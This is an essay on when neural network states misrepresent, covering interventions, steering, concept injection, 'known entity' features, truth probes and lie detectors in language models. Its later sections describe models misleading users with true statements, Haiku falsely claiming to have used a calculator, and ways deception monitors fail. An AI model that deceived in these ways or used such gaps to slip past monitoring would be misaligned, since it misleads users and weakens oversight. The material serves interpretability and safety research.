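Harding's third criterion is the most disputed. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps conditions similar to the first two and drops the third. On his account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. He considers these conditions jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

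Yetman argues that success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is correct. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will get lost every time if she holds it upside down. Another driver, whose map is wrong about everything except the highways, will do well if she stays on the highways. Yetman concludes that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and needn't be among the criteria.

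The examples show that a wrong output is poor evidence of a wrong representation, but not that a representation could be incapable of error. The map with the wrong side streets misrepresents Toronto even while the driver is on the highway, and the example depends on that. Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and she says that misrepresentation usually but not always makes performance worse. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false. But a state that counts as knowledge because it is true might have been false in other circumstances, and then it would have been a mistaken belief.

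*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes. It requires beliefs to be accurate, and a state that can be more or less accurate can presumably be inaccurate. The paper therefore allows for error without listing it as a separate criterion, which is compatible with Harding's position. Chalmers also allows for error in representations that aren't like sentences, since he holds that the content of a map-like representation in the brain can be true or false.

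*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) keeps the criterion but changes the test. Researchers copy the information that activations carry about a property into a run on an input that lacks the property, for example by copying the horse information into the run on the teapot. If this predictably makes the network more likely to treat the input as having the property, the activations can misrepresent that property.

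This version is easier to apply because researchers needn't find a natural mistake first, but it is hard to distinguish from a test of use. Any feature that reliably makes the classifier answer "horse" would pass, including one that represents horses or cows at night, since a teapot is neither a horse nor a cow at night. Harding's version is stricter because it requires researchers to identify a state that was already wrong before anyone intervened.

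### A circuit that compares two pairs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a small example in which every step is visible. The task is to decide whether two pairs of things are alike. They are alike if the items match within both pairs or within neither. For example, two black diamonds are like two smiling faces, and two different shapes are like two different faces. Psychologists have used this task with chimpanzees and young children.

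A simple circuit can solve this. One node is 1 if the two shapes match and 0 if they don't, and a second does the same for the faces. The output is 1 if the two nodes have the same value. Suppose both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets the faces node to 0. The node now has the value that normally means the faces don't match, so the output is wrong. The table gives all four cases.

| Shapes match | Faces match | Normal output | Output with the faces node set to 0 |
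|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0, wrong |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1, wrong |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0, correct |
| No | No | 1 | 1, correct |

The output is wrong exactly when the faces match and the node has the wrong value, so Geiger and colleagues count the node as meeting all three of Harding's criteria. But this result assumes that the shapes node is right. If both nodes were wrong, the mistakes would cancel out and the output would be correct, so a correct output doesn't guarantee that the states that produced it were correct.

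A neural network has no node labelled "faces match", so researchers need a way to decide whether it contains one in effect. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction, which compares what happens to a network and a simpler model when someone intervenes on each. The network implements the circuit if

translate(result of change i in the network) = result of the matching change in the circuit

for all the relevant changes. In a small network that they describe, two neurons do the job of the faces node. The neurons have equal values when the faces match and unequal values when they don't, so making them unequal corresponds to setting the node to 0.

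In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues trained a network on this task and couldn't match the circuit's nodes to separate groups of neurons, but they found the circuit after rotating the space of activations, that is, reading the activations along new directions. The state that represents "the faces match" may therefore be a direction, like the features that researchers steer in language models, rather than a neuron.

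### The circuit that makes no mistakes

Suppose a network behaves like this circuit except that it treats a smile and a smirk as a match. If we describe the network using this circuit, which it implements only approximately, we can naturally say that it answers wrongly because it misrepresents those two faces as the same. But the network exactly implements another circuit, whose node has the value 1 when the faces match or when they are a smile and a smirk, and under that description the node's value is correct.

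Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation depends on preferring some descriptions to others, even when the preferred description is less accurate. This is the disjunction problem again, even though researchers can intervene on anything in this setting.

More experiments that set the node's value wouldn't decide between the two circuits, because the circuits differ only in how the node gets its value, and the experimenter bypasses that part. The experiments do show that the rest of the network responds to the node's firing in the same way whether the input is a smile and a smirk or two smiles. Someone who thinks a state's content comes from how the system uses it could take this as a reason to call the firing at a smile and a smirk an error. A defender of the second circuit could answer that the later steps respond to "a match, or a smile and a smirk" in every case.

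Geiger and colleagues offer two reasons to prefer the original circuit. First, the network may be part of a larger system that treats its answer about the smirk as an error and tends to correct it. The original circuit would then describe what the network is moving towards. Second, the original circuit is simpler, and simpler descriptions may better predict what a system will do next. The first reason seems stronger because it rests on a fact about the system, but it applies only if someone or something does correct the answer.

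When the task is open-ended, a simple description is useful because it predicts answers to new problems. If a child solves the problem with shapes and faces, researchers may guess that she is comparing two judgments of sameness. They would then expect her to succeed with a pair of arrows too, provided that she can tell up from down. If she fails, her internal state probably represents sameness of faces at most. Researchers could not predict how she would do with arrows from a list of her past answers.

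The choice of description matters even more if researchers can translate a network's states however they like. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical system implements any computation. Chalmers replied that the parts of the computation must correspond to parts of the system with the same causal relations. Geiger and colleagues report a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that this requirement is not enough. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

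The translations in that proof are contrived, and Sutter and colleagues found them hard to construct in practice. Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues think this restriction may be justified if it picks out states that the network natively uses, since those should better predict its behaviour on new inputs. But some small networks use non-linear codes, which linear translations may miss.

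### Golden Gate Claude and the imaginary bug

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature held at a high level. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments, holding the feature at ten times its usual maximum made Claude claim to be the bridge.

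Yetman counts features like this as representations, partly because steering them changes behaviour in ways that fit their labels. For example, the unsteered model named physics as the most interesting science, but chose neuroscience when researchers turned up the brain sciences feature. This is good evidence that the features affect what the model writes about.

This experiment is weaker evidence that the model uses the bridge feature as a sign that the bridge is present, or even that the text is about it. A feature that only made words about the bridge more likely could produce much of the same behaviour. Ordinary text about the bridge also doesn't make a model output claims that it is a bridge. At ten times its usual maximum, the feature has a value that the later layers never received in training, so they may respond differently than they do to a normal firing.

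Templeton and colleagues' code error feature gives clearer evidence. When they turned it up while Claude was reading a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they turned it down for a program with a bug, Claude predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. If the feature only made Claude write about errors, that would explain the first result but not the second. Claude seems to have used the feature as a sign of whether the code had a bug.

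The Othello experiments are convincing for a similar reason. Choosing moves that suit an altered board requires more than mentioning the altered square. Yetman adds a complication from work by Nanda and colleagues (2023). Late in a game, nearly every empty square is a legal move, and the network often selects a move before it has computed the state of the board. Altering a square then might not change the network's move, even though the board state guided its moves earlier in the game.

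A forced firing that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the network never uses the feature. Two features might also each be enough to produce the same answer. Yetman compares this to a grease fire and a lightning strike that set a house alight at the same moment. Preventing only one wouldn't have saved the house. Researchers can at least rerun a network on the same input, changing a different combination of features each time.

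### A direction that works for the wrong reason

An intervention can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen when researchers copy the activation along a single direction from one run of a model to another.

Suppose a classifier's activations have a direction c that reads 10 for horses and 0 for cows, but no later layer uses it. Another direction, d, has a strong effect on the later layers, but it reads 0 for every normal picture. The directions are perpendicular and have length one. Neither represents horses in Harding's sense, because c has information without use and d has use without information. Now consider the direction halfway between them:

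v = (c + d)/√2

Along v, the horse picture reads 10/√2 and the cow picture reads 0. Copying the horse's reading into the run on the cow therefore adds

(10/√2)v = 5c + 5d

to the activations. The addition of 5c does nothing, but the addition of 5d affects the later layers and may make the classifier answer "horse". A researcher would find that v carries information about horses and that changing it changes the answer. It would be natural to conclude that the classifier uses v to recognise horses, although it never normally uses d for anything.

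Copying the readings along c and d separately would reveal the problem, because only copying along their mixture has an effect. The later layers don't use c, and the two pictures have the same reading along d. Makelov and colleagues found such illusions in real language models, including in a task where the model has to work out which of two people a sentence is about.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition is too broad because it can count even sensible explanations as illusions. A network with distributed codes may well contain partly unused directions. Still, the example shows why Harding wants more than one test. The danger is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, since they may find a dormant one that no natural input would activate.

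### Concept injection

When researchers force a feature to fire in a language model, they can also ask the model whether it has noticed anything. Jack Lindsey did this with several versions of Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the model's activations for a prompt about a word and subtracted the average activations for prompts about other words, which gave him a direction for the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, and added the direction to its activations during an unrelated conversation.

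Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. It almost never reported an injection when there hadn't been one. The model usually missed injections that were too weak, and when they were too strong, the concept tended to dominate its output.

When a bread feature is forced to fire during a conversation about tax, the model may start writing about bread as if it were the topic, or it may correctly report an injected thought about bread. So whether a forced firing results in a false claim can depend on how the rest of the model processes it.

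In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the earlier activations, the model was more likely to answer that the word was intended, and it sometimes gave a made-up reason. Here the forced firing led to a false claim about the model's own intentions, not about the presence of bread.

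Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) found that models can detect an injection without having access to its content. A model may detect that something is unusual about its activations without identifying whether it concerns bread or horses. A correct report that an injection occurred is therefore no evidence that the injected direction represents what the researchers think it does.

Naming the concept is better evidence, but a model could name it correctly without examining its own state. Adding a direction for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is, so a model that has noticed something odd and has to guess might guess "bread". That answer would still suggest that the direction has something to do with bread.

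### Stimulating the face area

Neuroscientists can force parts of a human brain to fire, and the patient can describe the result. *Facephenes and rainbows* (Schalk, Kapeller et al., 2017) describes a man who had electrodes on the underside of his brain for medical reasons. Some of the electrodes lay over an area that responded much more strongly to faces than to other things. When the researchers passed a current through them, the man saw a face on whatever he was looking at, even a box. Stimulating a nearby area that responded more strongly to colour made him see rainbows.

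The object didn't seem to change, apart from the face that appeared on it. Other studies had found that activity in face areas also carries information about things that aren't faces. If the brain used that information to see boxes, stimulating those areas might have distorted the box. Schalk and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't assume the brain uses all the information they can decode from it, and Harding separates information from use for the same reason.

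The experiment resembles a forced firing at a teapot more than it resembles Golden Gate Claude, because the man saw a face where there wasn't one and didn't merely start talking about faces. It seems right to say that his experience misrepresented the box, even though an electrode had caused it. This could be true even if he wasn't fooled, just as people who know that a stick in water is straight still see it as bent.

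But his report is a kind of evidence we can't get from a classifier. We know what it is like to see a face, and we can take his word that this was similar. If an image classifier labels a teapot "horse", we know only that the forced firing affected its output as a horse would. Even so, we can't tell from the stimulation whether the area represents faces or only arrangements of two eyes and a mouth, since the man could see an illusory face in either case.

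### Whose mistake a forced firing is

When an experimenter forces a feature to fire, the feature may misrepresent the input even though every part of the network is working as it should. Similarly, if someone pushes the needle of a fuel gauge to "full" while the tank is empty, the reading is false, but the gauge hasn't malfunctioned. A driver who trusts it and runs out of petrol hasn't necessarily been careless.

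Geiger and colleagues explain that setting a node to 0 replaces the rule that normally determines its value with a constant, and the result is strictly a different model. So when an experimenter makes a horse feature fire without a horse, the part of the network that normally decides whether there is a horse can't have made a mistake, because the experimenter has overridden it. The later layers are unchanged, so they respond as they would have if the feature had fired by itself.

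Whether the state misrepresents anything depends on what gives it its content. Harding calls a representation incorrect if it leads the later parts of a system to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. A horse feature that makes the classifier treat a teapot as a horse fits that description, even if an experimenter turned it on. Millikan's theory, which bases content on the needs of the parts that use a state, seems to give the same result. Neander's theory bases content on what the producing system has the function of responding to, and here that system hasn't responded to anything. She could still say that the state means *horse*, but it would be odd to attribute the error to that system.

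A forced firing can be a misrepresentation without being the network's error. The experimenter has supplied a false signal, and the later layers have no way of checking it, though a model that detects the injection is a partial exception. An accidental fault in a computer chip could put the later layers in exactly the same state, but then it would be more natural to say that the system had made a mistake.

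Forcing the horse feature to fire at a teapot therefore can't establish that its natural firing at a cow was a mistake. It can show how the firing affects the rest of the network, which helps determine what would make a firing false. Researchers would still need Harding's correction test to find out whether the firing at the cow caused a wrong answer.

In a language model, researchers can test for a wider range of effects. They could give the model a story about an unnamed animal in a dark field and raise the horse feature to a normal value. If the feature means *horse*, the model should write about saddles and hooves. If it means *horse or cow at night*, the model should sometimes write about milking.

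## Observed cases: misfiring features and probes in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a false answer from the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to features that had fired without intervention. The model had credited a famous paper to someone who didn't write it while features labelled "known answer" and "known entity" were active. If "known answer" is the right label, that feature fired when the model didn't know the answer, and a false answer followed. That would be a mistake by the network itself, and activation records had contained no clear example of one.

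### Declining by default

After pre-training, a model guesses when it has to complete a sentence about someone it doesn't know. When Haiku had to continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as ordinary text, it wrote "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because sentences like that usually end with a sport. Fine-tuning teaches the model to decline questions about people it doesn't know when it answers as an assistant. A paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how the model does this.

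Features that fire in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline questions by default. "Unknown name" features, which seem to fire whenever a name appears, add to this tendency. In the question about Batkin, the "can't answer" features outweigh features that favor naming a sport. In a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

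The researchers checked this by steering. When they turned up the "known" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned down the "known answer" features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

A feature that fires by default can be active at the wrong time without having detected anything. For example, an "unknown name" feature may fire on a familiar name only because the features that normally suppress it were too weak.

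### The paper Karpathy didn't write

The researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who is well known for his work on deep learning. Haiku wrongly named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by other people. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name one.

Several of the "known" features that fired for Jordan also fired for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers heavily suppressed these features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls such firing a "misfire" and says it incorrectly suppresses the default.

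The evidence that the firing contributed to the false answer is fairly good, because the researchers both strengthened and suppressed the features, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. The experiment resembles Harding's correction test. But suppressing the "known answer" features also made the model hesitate about Jordan, whose sport it could otherwise name correctly. So the refusal in the Karpathy case shows that these features help the model to answer, but it doesn't show that their firing was false.

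The firing was correct if the features represent "known entity" but false if they represent "known answer". The model knew of Karpathy, since it needed to know his field to make such a plausible guess. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, which doesn't fit this example well.

The theories of content also disagree about whether this feature misfired. On a use-based theory like Millikan's, it represents something like *answer available*, because it stops the model from declining, which helps only if the model has the answer. The feature therefore misfired on Karpathy. On a theory like Neander's, the feature was right about Karpathy if familiar names activate it, and the network's mistake was to treat a familiar name as enough to answer.

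The supposed referent of a "known answer" feature is also unusual. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, activations would encode the first kind and weights the second. The feature would then be an active state about a dispositional one. A researcher therefore can't tell from the prompt alone whether it fired correctly, and has to test what the model can answer.

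The researchers had to steer much more strongly than the features normally fire, and turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. A better test of the label would ask the model about many facts concerning one person, only some of which it knows. If the feature fires equally for all of them, "familiar name" fits it better than "known answer".

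### Two right answers

An earlier study gave "known" an exact definition. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and they discarded the rest. Then they gave each feature of a sparse autoencoder a score:

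score = share of known entities it fires on − share of unknown entities it fires on

In the small model Gemma 2 2B, some features scored well on all four types of entity. The best "known" feature among them fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" feature fired on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

By this definition, the model can know a player and still be wrong about where he was born, so the feature's firing may not be a false activation even when the answer is wrong. Ferrando and colleagues also recorded the features at the last token of the name. In a sentence that begins "The player LeBron James was born in", the model processes the name before the words about birth, so the feature's value at the name can't depend on whether the model knows his birthplace. At that point it can indicate at most that the model probably knows something about him.

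The features still affect whether the model answers. On 100 questions about unknown entities, turning up the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every time, but turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. This suggests that fine-tuning gave an existing mechanism a new use. If function determines content, fine-tuning might also have changed the meaning of the same direction from something like *familiar* to something like *safe to answer*.

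### Familiar but wrong

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared familiarity with accuracy in four Polish language models, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories, including athletes and cities. Brzezinka reports each detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linear probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model.

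The models' answers were much worse than that. Each model described each of the 42 famous athletes five times. Under a strict standard, the smallest model described none of them correctly all five times, and the largest did so for 19. That standard also failed some answers that were merely cut short, and under a more lenient one the counts were 6 and 33. Small models often identified the person correctly and then invented an achievement, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. It was much harder to predict from the activations which answers about famous athletes would be correct. The best probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but Brzezinka calls that result suggestive because other results were inconsistent.

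The models also refused only twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented. Familiarity with an athlete was easy to read from the models' activations, but it almost never led them to hold back. A monitor that reads "unknown" from such a model can warn a user that the answer is probably invented, but it can't predict that the model will decline.

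Something can also be "unknown" to a model and still exist. One measure, based on how concentrated a model's activity is, separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well as it separated them from invented ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave towards concepts that don't exist much as they behave towards rare ones. A model may therefore be unable to distinguish a real village it has never read about from an invented one.

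Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined why familiar subjects cause trouble for detectors. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city, although he was born in Honolulu. If it has hardly encountered a person, it may just pick a likely city. To tell the two kinds of error apart, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the prediction changed. They classed an error as the first kind, "associated", if the change exceeded the average for correct answers.

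Of Llama 3's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were other errors. Detectors that used the model's internal states distinguished other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting method makes some similarity between associated errors and correct answers inevitable, but they also found similarity in measurements they hadn't used for sorting.

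The label "hallucination" is wrong for this detector, which seems to pick up fairly well whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject. The lack of a warning about Obama and Chicago correctly indicates that the model is recalling something, but doesn't indicate whether the answer is true. The difference between recall and truth matters most for famous subjects. In the most popular third of subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors, so about three in ten errors were the kind that detectors tend to miss.

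Newer models also claim to recognise people who don't exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14–20% of invented names. This is evidence about the models' outputs, and we would need to examine their activations to find out whether "known" features were responsible.

### A truth probe and the word "not"

Researchers have also tried to detect truth directly, rather than familiarity. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) ran true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements through a language model, and trained probes to tell them apart from the model's activations. The probes also did well on subjects left out of their training.

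Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", made from "The earth orbits the sun". The table gives their probes' accuracy at layer 56 of 60. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score roughly 0.5.

| Statements | Original | Negated, with no negations in training | Negated, after training on negations from the other subject |
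|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Companies | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

A probe that ignored the word "not" and judged the rest of each sentence as before would be right about only 18% of the negated facts. The actual probe was right about 37%, which is between that and the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that it was partly responding to the sentence without its "not".

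Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other property that goes with truth in the training statements. The network itself might instead have confused "doesn't orbit" with "orbits", but that is hard to believe of a model able to write fluent English. The probes' failure is another case of the disjunction problem. The training statements have to be settled facts so that people can label them true or false, and for settled facts *true* coincides with *believed by most Westerners* and with *true and easy to verify online*. We therefore can't tell from a probe's accuracy on such statements which of these properties it detects.

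A probe's output may also reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the network represents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this worry for the network trained on Othello, from which probes read the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training, and compute the board state, even if the network did not represent the board. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were small neural networks with several layers, so this worry applies more to them than to a linear probe.

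Another method, by Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), does without marked statements. It looks for a reading that behaves like a probability, so that

P(statement) + P(negation) ≈ 1

This method also proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations. They point out that too many properties satisfy the condition. For example, *true in the Sherlock Holmes stories* satisfies it, or very nearly, because in the stories Holmes either lives in Baker Street or doesn't.

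Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that works across such combinations, using a simple probe that compares the average activations for true and false statements. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they found that the direction could differ even between closely related groups, such as positive and negative statements about the locations of cities. For more complex sentences, their probes worked better at later layers, as one would expect if the model evaluated "A and B" only after evaluating each half.

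One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having a single feature for truth. If so, a probe that fails on negations may be detecting a real feature, but its label is too broad. The label "true affirmative statement about a city" would be accurate, and a monitor could rely on the probe for affirmative statements about cities.

### Four standards for belief

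*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, which Herrmann and Levinstein wrote after these results, sets out four standards for counting a state as something like a belief. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the model's state be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to be right. This requirement has a precedent in the philosophical principle of charity, under which someone interpreting an unknown language starts with simple subjects, such as whether it is raining, and assumes that the speaker is usually right about them. True beliefs are also supposed to explain why the model performs well, and mostly false beliefs couldn't explain that.

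A coherent method for reading a model's beliefs should give the same reading when a statement is rephrased and the opposite reading when it is negated. If it can read the model's beliefs that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, it should also give a sensible reading for the two claims together. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, they can check that the method gives opposite readings for the claims that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd, without knowing which is true.

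Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. This standard is partly for researchers' benefit, because a model could track truth differently in each subject, but then nobody could read its beliefs on a new one. Marks and Tegmark's results are weak evidence against uniformity, though better methods might find a more complicated scheme that works across all subjects.

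Use requires that the state guide what the model writes in the way a belief would. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards *false* and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. Use is harder to test for representations of truth than for representations of grammar, because a model's output also depends on its goals. For example, true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceitful one, but the two would write different things.

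Together, the standards can be used to judge whether a false reading is due to the probe, its label or the model. The probe that failed on sentences containing "not" was accurate but incoherent, so the probe or its label is at fault. If a probe's readings passed all four tests on settled facts, the probe then labeled "Sydney is the capital of Australia" true, and the model recommended Sydney to someone looking for the parliament, it would be reasonable to say that the model was wrong about Australia. Herrmann and Levinstein start from true beliefs for this reason, and hope to extend the method to systematically false ones. The standards rule out some rival labels but not all, since *believed by most Westerners* may still agree with *true* on every statement anyone can check.

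They do not specify how stable a model's beliefs should be during a conversation, which matters because a model can be asked to speak as someone else.

### Whose deception?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers told Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked it for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the preschool instruction, it answered correctly. Features for role-playing as a child had boosted the features for "I don't know". The study is informal and concerns a single prompt, but it shows how a feature labelled "unknown answer" can fire even when the model is able to give the answer. The feature misfired if its label means that the model lacks the answer, but it fired correctly if the label means that the speaker, here a preschool child, doesn't know it.

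Labels such as "deception" and "being tested" are ambiguous in the same way, and they also leave unclear whether the text mentions something or asserts it. The table lists three readings for four labels.

| Label | What the text is about | Someone in the text, or a role | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown answer" | An unsolved problem | The child it plays doesn't know | It has no answer to give |
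| "Deception" | Fraud or lying | A character lies | It is misleading its user |
| "Being tested" | Exams | A character sits an exam | It treats the conversation as a test |
| "Fear" | Phobias | A character is afraid | It is in a state that works like fear |

People who build a monitor usually want a feature that fits the last column, but the examples used to label it may all fit the first. To tell the two apart, researchers need texts that fit one column but not the other. When a model accurately summarises a news report about fraud, for example, a feature for the topic of deception should fire, but not one for the model's own deception. A last-column feature for being tested should fire when the model has reason to think an ordinary-looking request is an evaluation, but not when the model is helping a student revise for an exam.

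Anthropic's research on refusals suggests that a model can have features of both sorts. Some respond to particular dangers, such as backdoors in code, and fire mostly in ordinary text. Others respond to many kinds of harmful request and typically fire when a user makes one in conversation. Dictionaries trained only on pre-training text contained very few refusal features. Someone who searches such a dictionary for the model's own deception might likewise find only features for deception as a topic and, with no better candidate, mislabel one of them as a feature for the model's own deception.

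### Lies without deception

Probes for deception often start from probes for truth. The forum post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* compares their appeal to that of a polygraph, since a system that controls what it says probably has less precise control over its internal states. But a polygraph records bodily reactions such as sweating, and a nervous person who tells the truth may sweat too. In that case the polygraph has measured the sweat correctly, and the mistake is to conclude from it that the person is lying.

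*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) questions whether detecting false statements is enough to detect deception. A seller who has driven a car only once, for example, can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying that it has never broken down on him. Berger tested three open models and found that some reliably deceived with statements that weren't false. If a truth probe correctly reads "true" for such a statement, a monitor that takes that to mean "no deception" is mistaken. A more accurate probe or a better network wouldn't fix this mistake.

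The reverse happens in fiction and role-play. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the role-playing feature and asked Haiku how old it was, it answered "I'm 5 years old!" A probe that flagged this as false would be right, though it would be odd to call the answer a lie if the model is playing a child. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) names role-play and spurious correlations as sources of failure. One remedy would be to train a probe to give very different readings for facts and lies but similar readings for factual and fictional stories, so that it is less likely to flag fiction as deception.

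Models also make false statements that they may not represent as false. When researchers asked Haiku for the cosine of 23423, which it couldn't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had none, and the researchers found no trace of the calculation, so the number seems to have been a guess. They call this bullshitting, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without regard for whether what one says is true. A probe that detects statements the model represents as false could be working correctly and still not fire on the number, because the model may not represent it as false.

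Lying usually means saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead. The label "lie" therefore presupposes a belief and an intention, and Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether current models have the states that lying requires. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception, which would at least make the labels more specific. If a probe trained on instructed falsehoods about geography raises an alarm during a conversation about tax, a monitor can conclude only that the activations resemble those for the falsehoods, so someone still has to read the conversation and check the figures.
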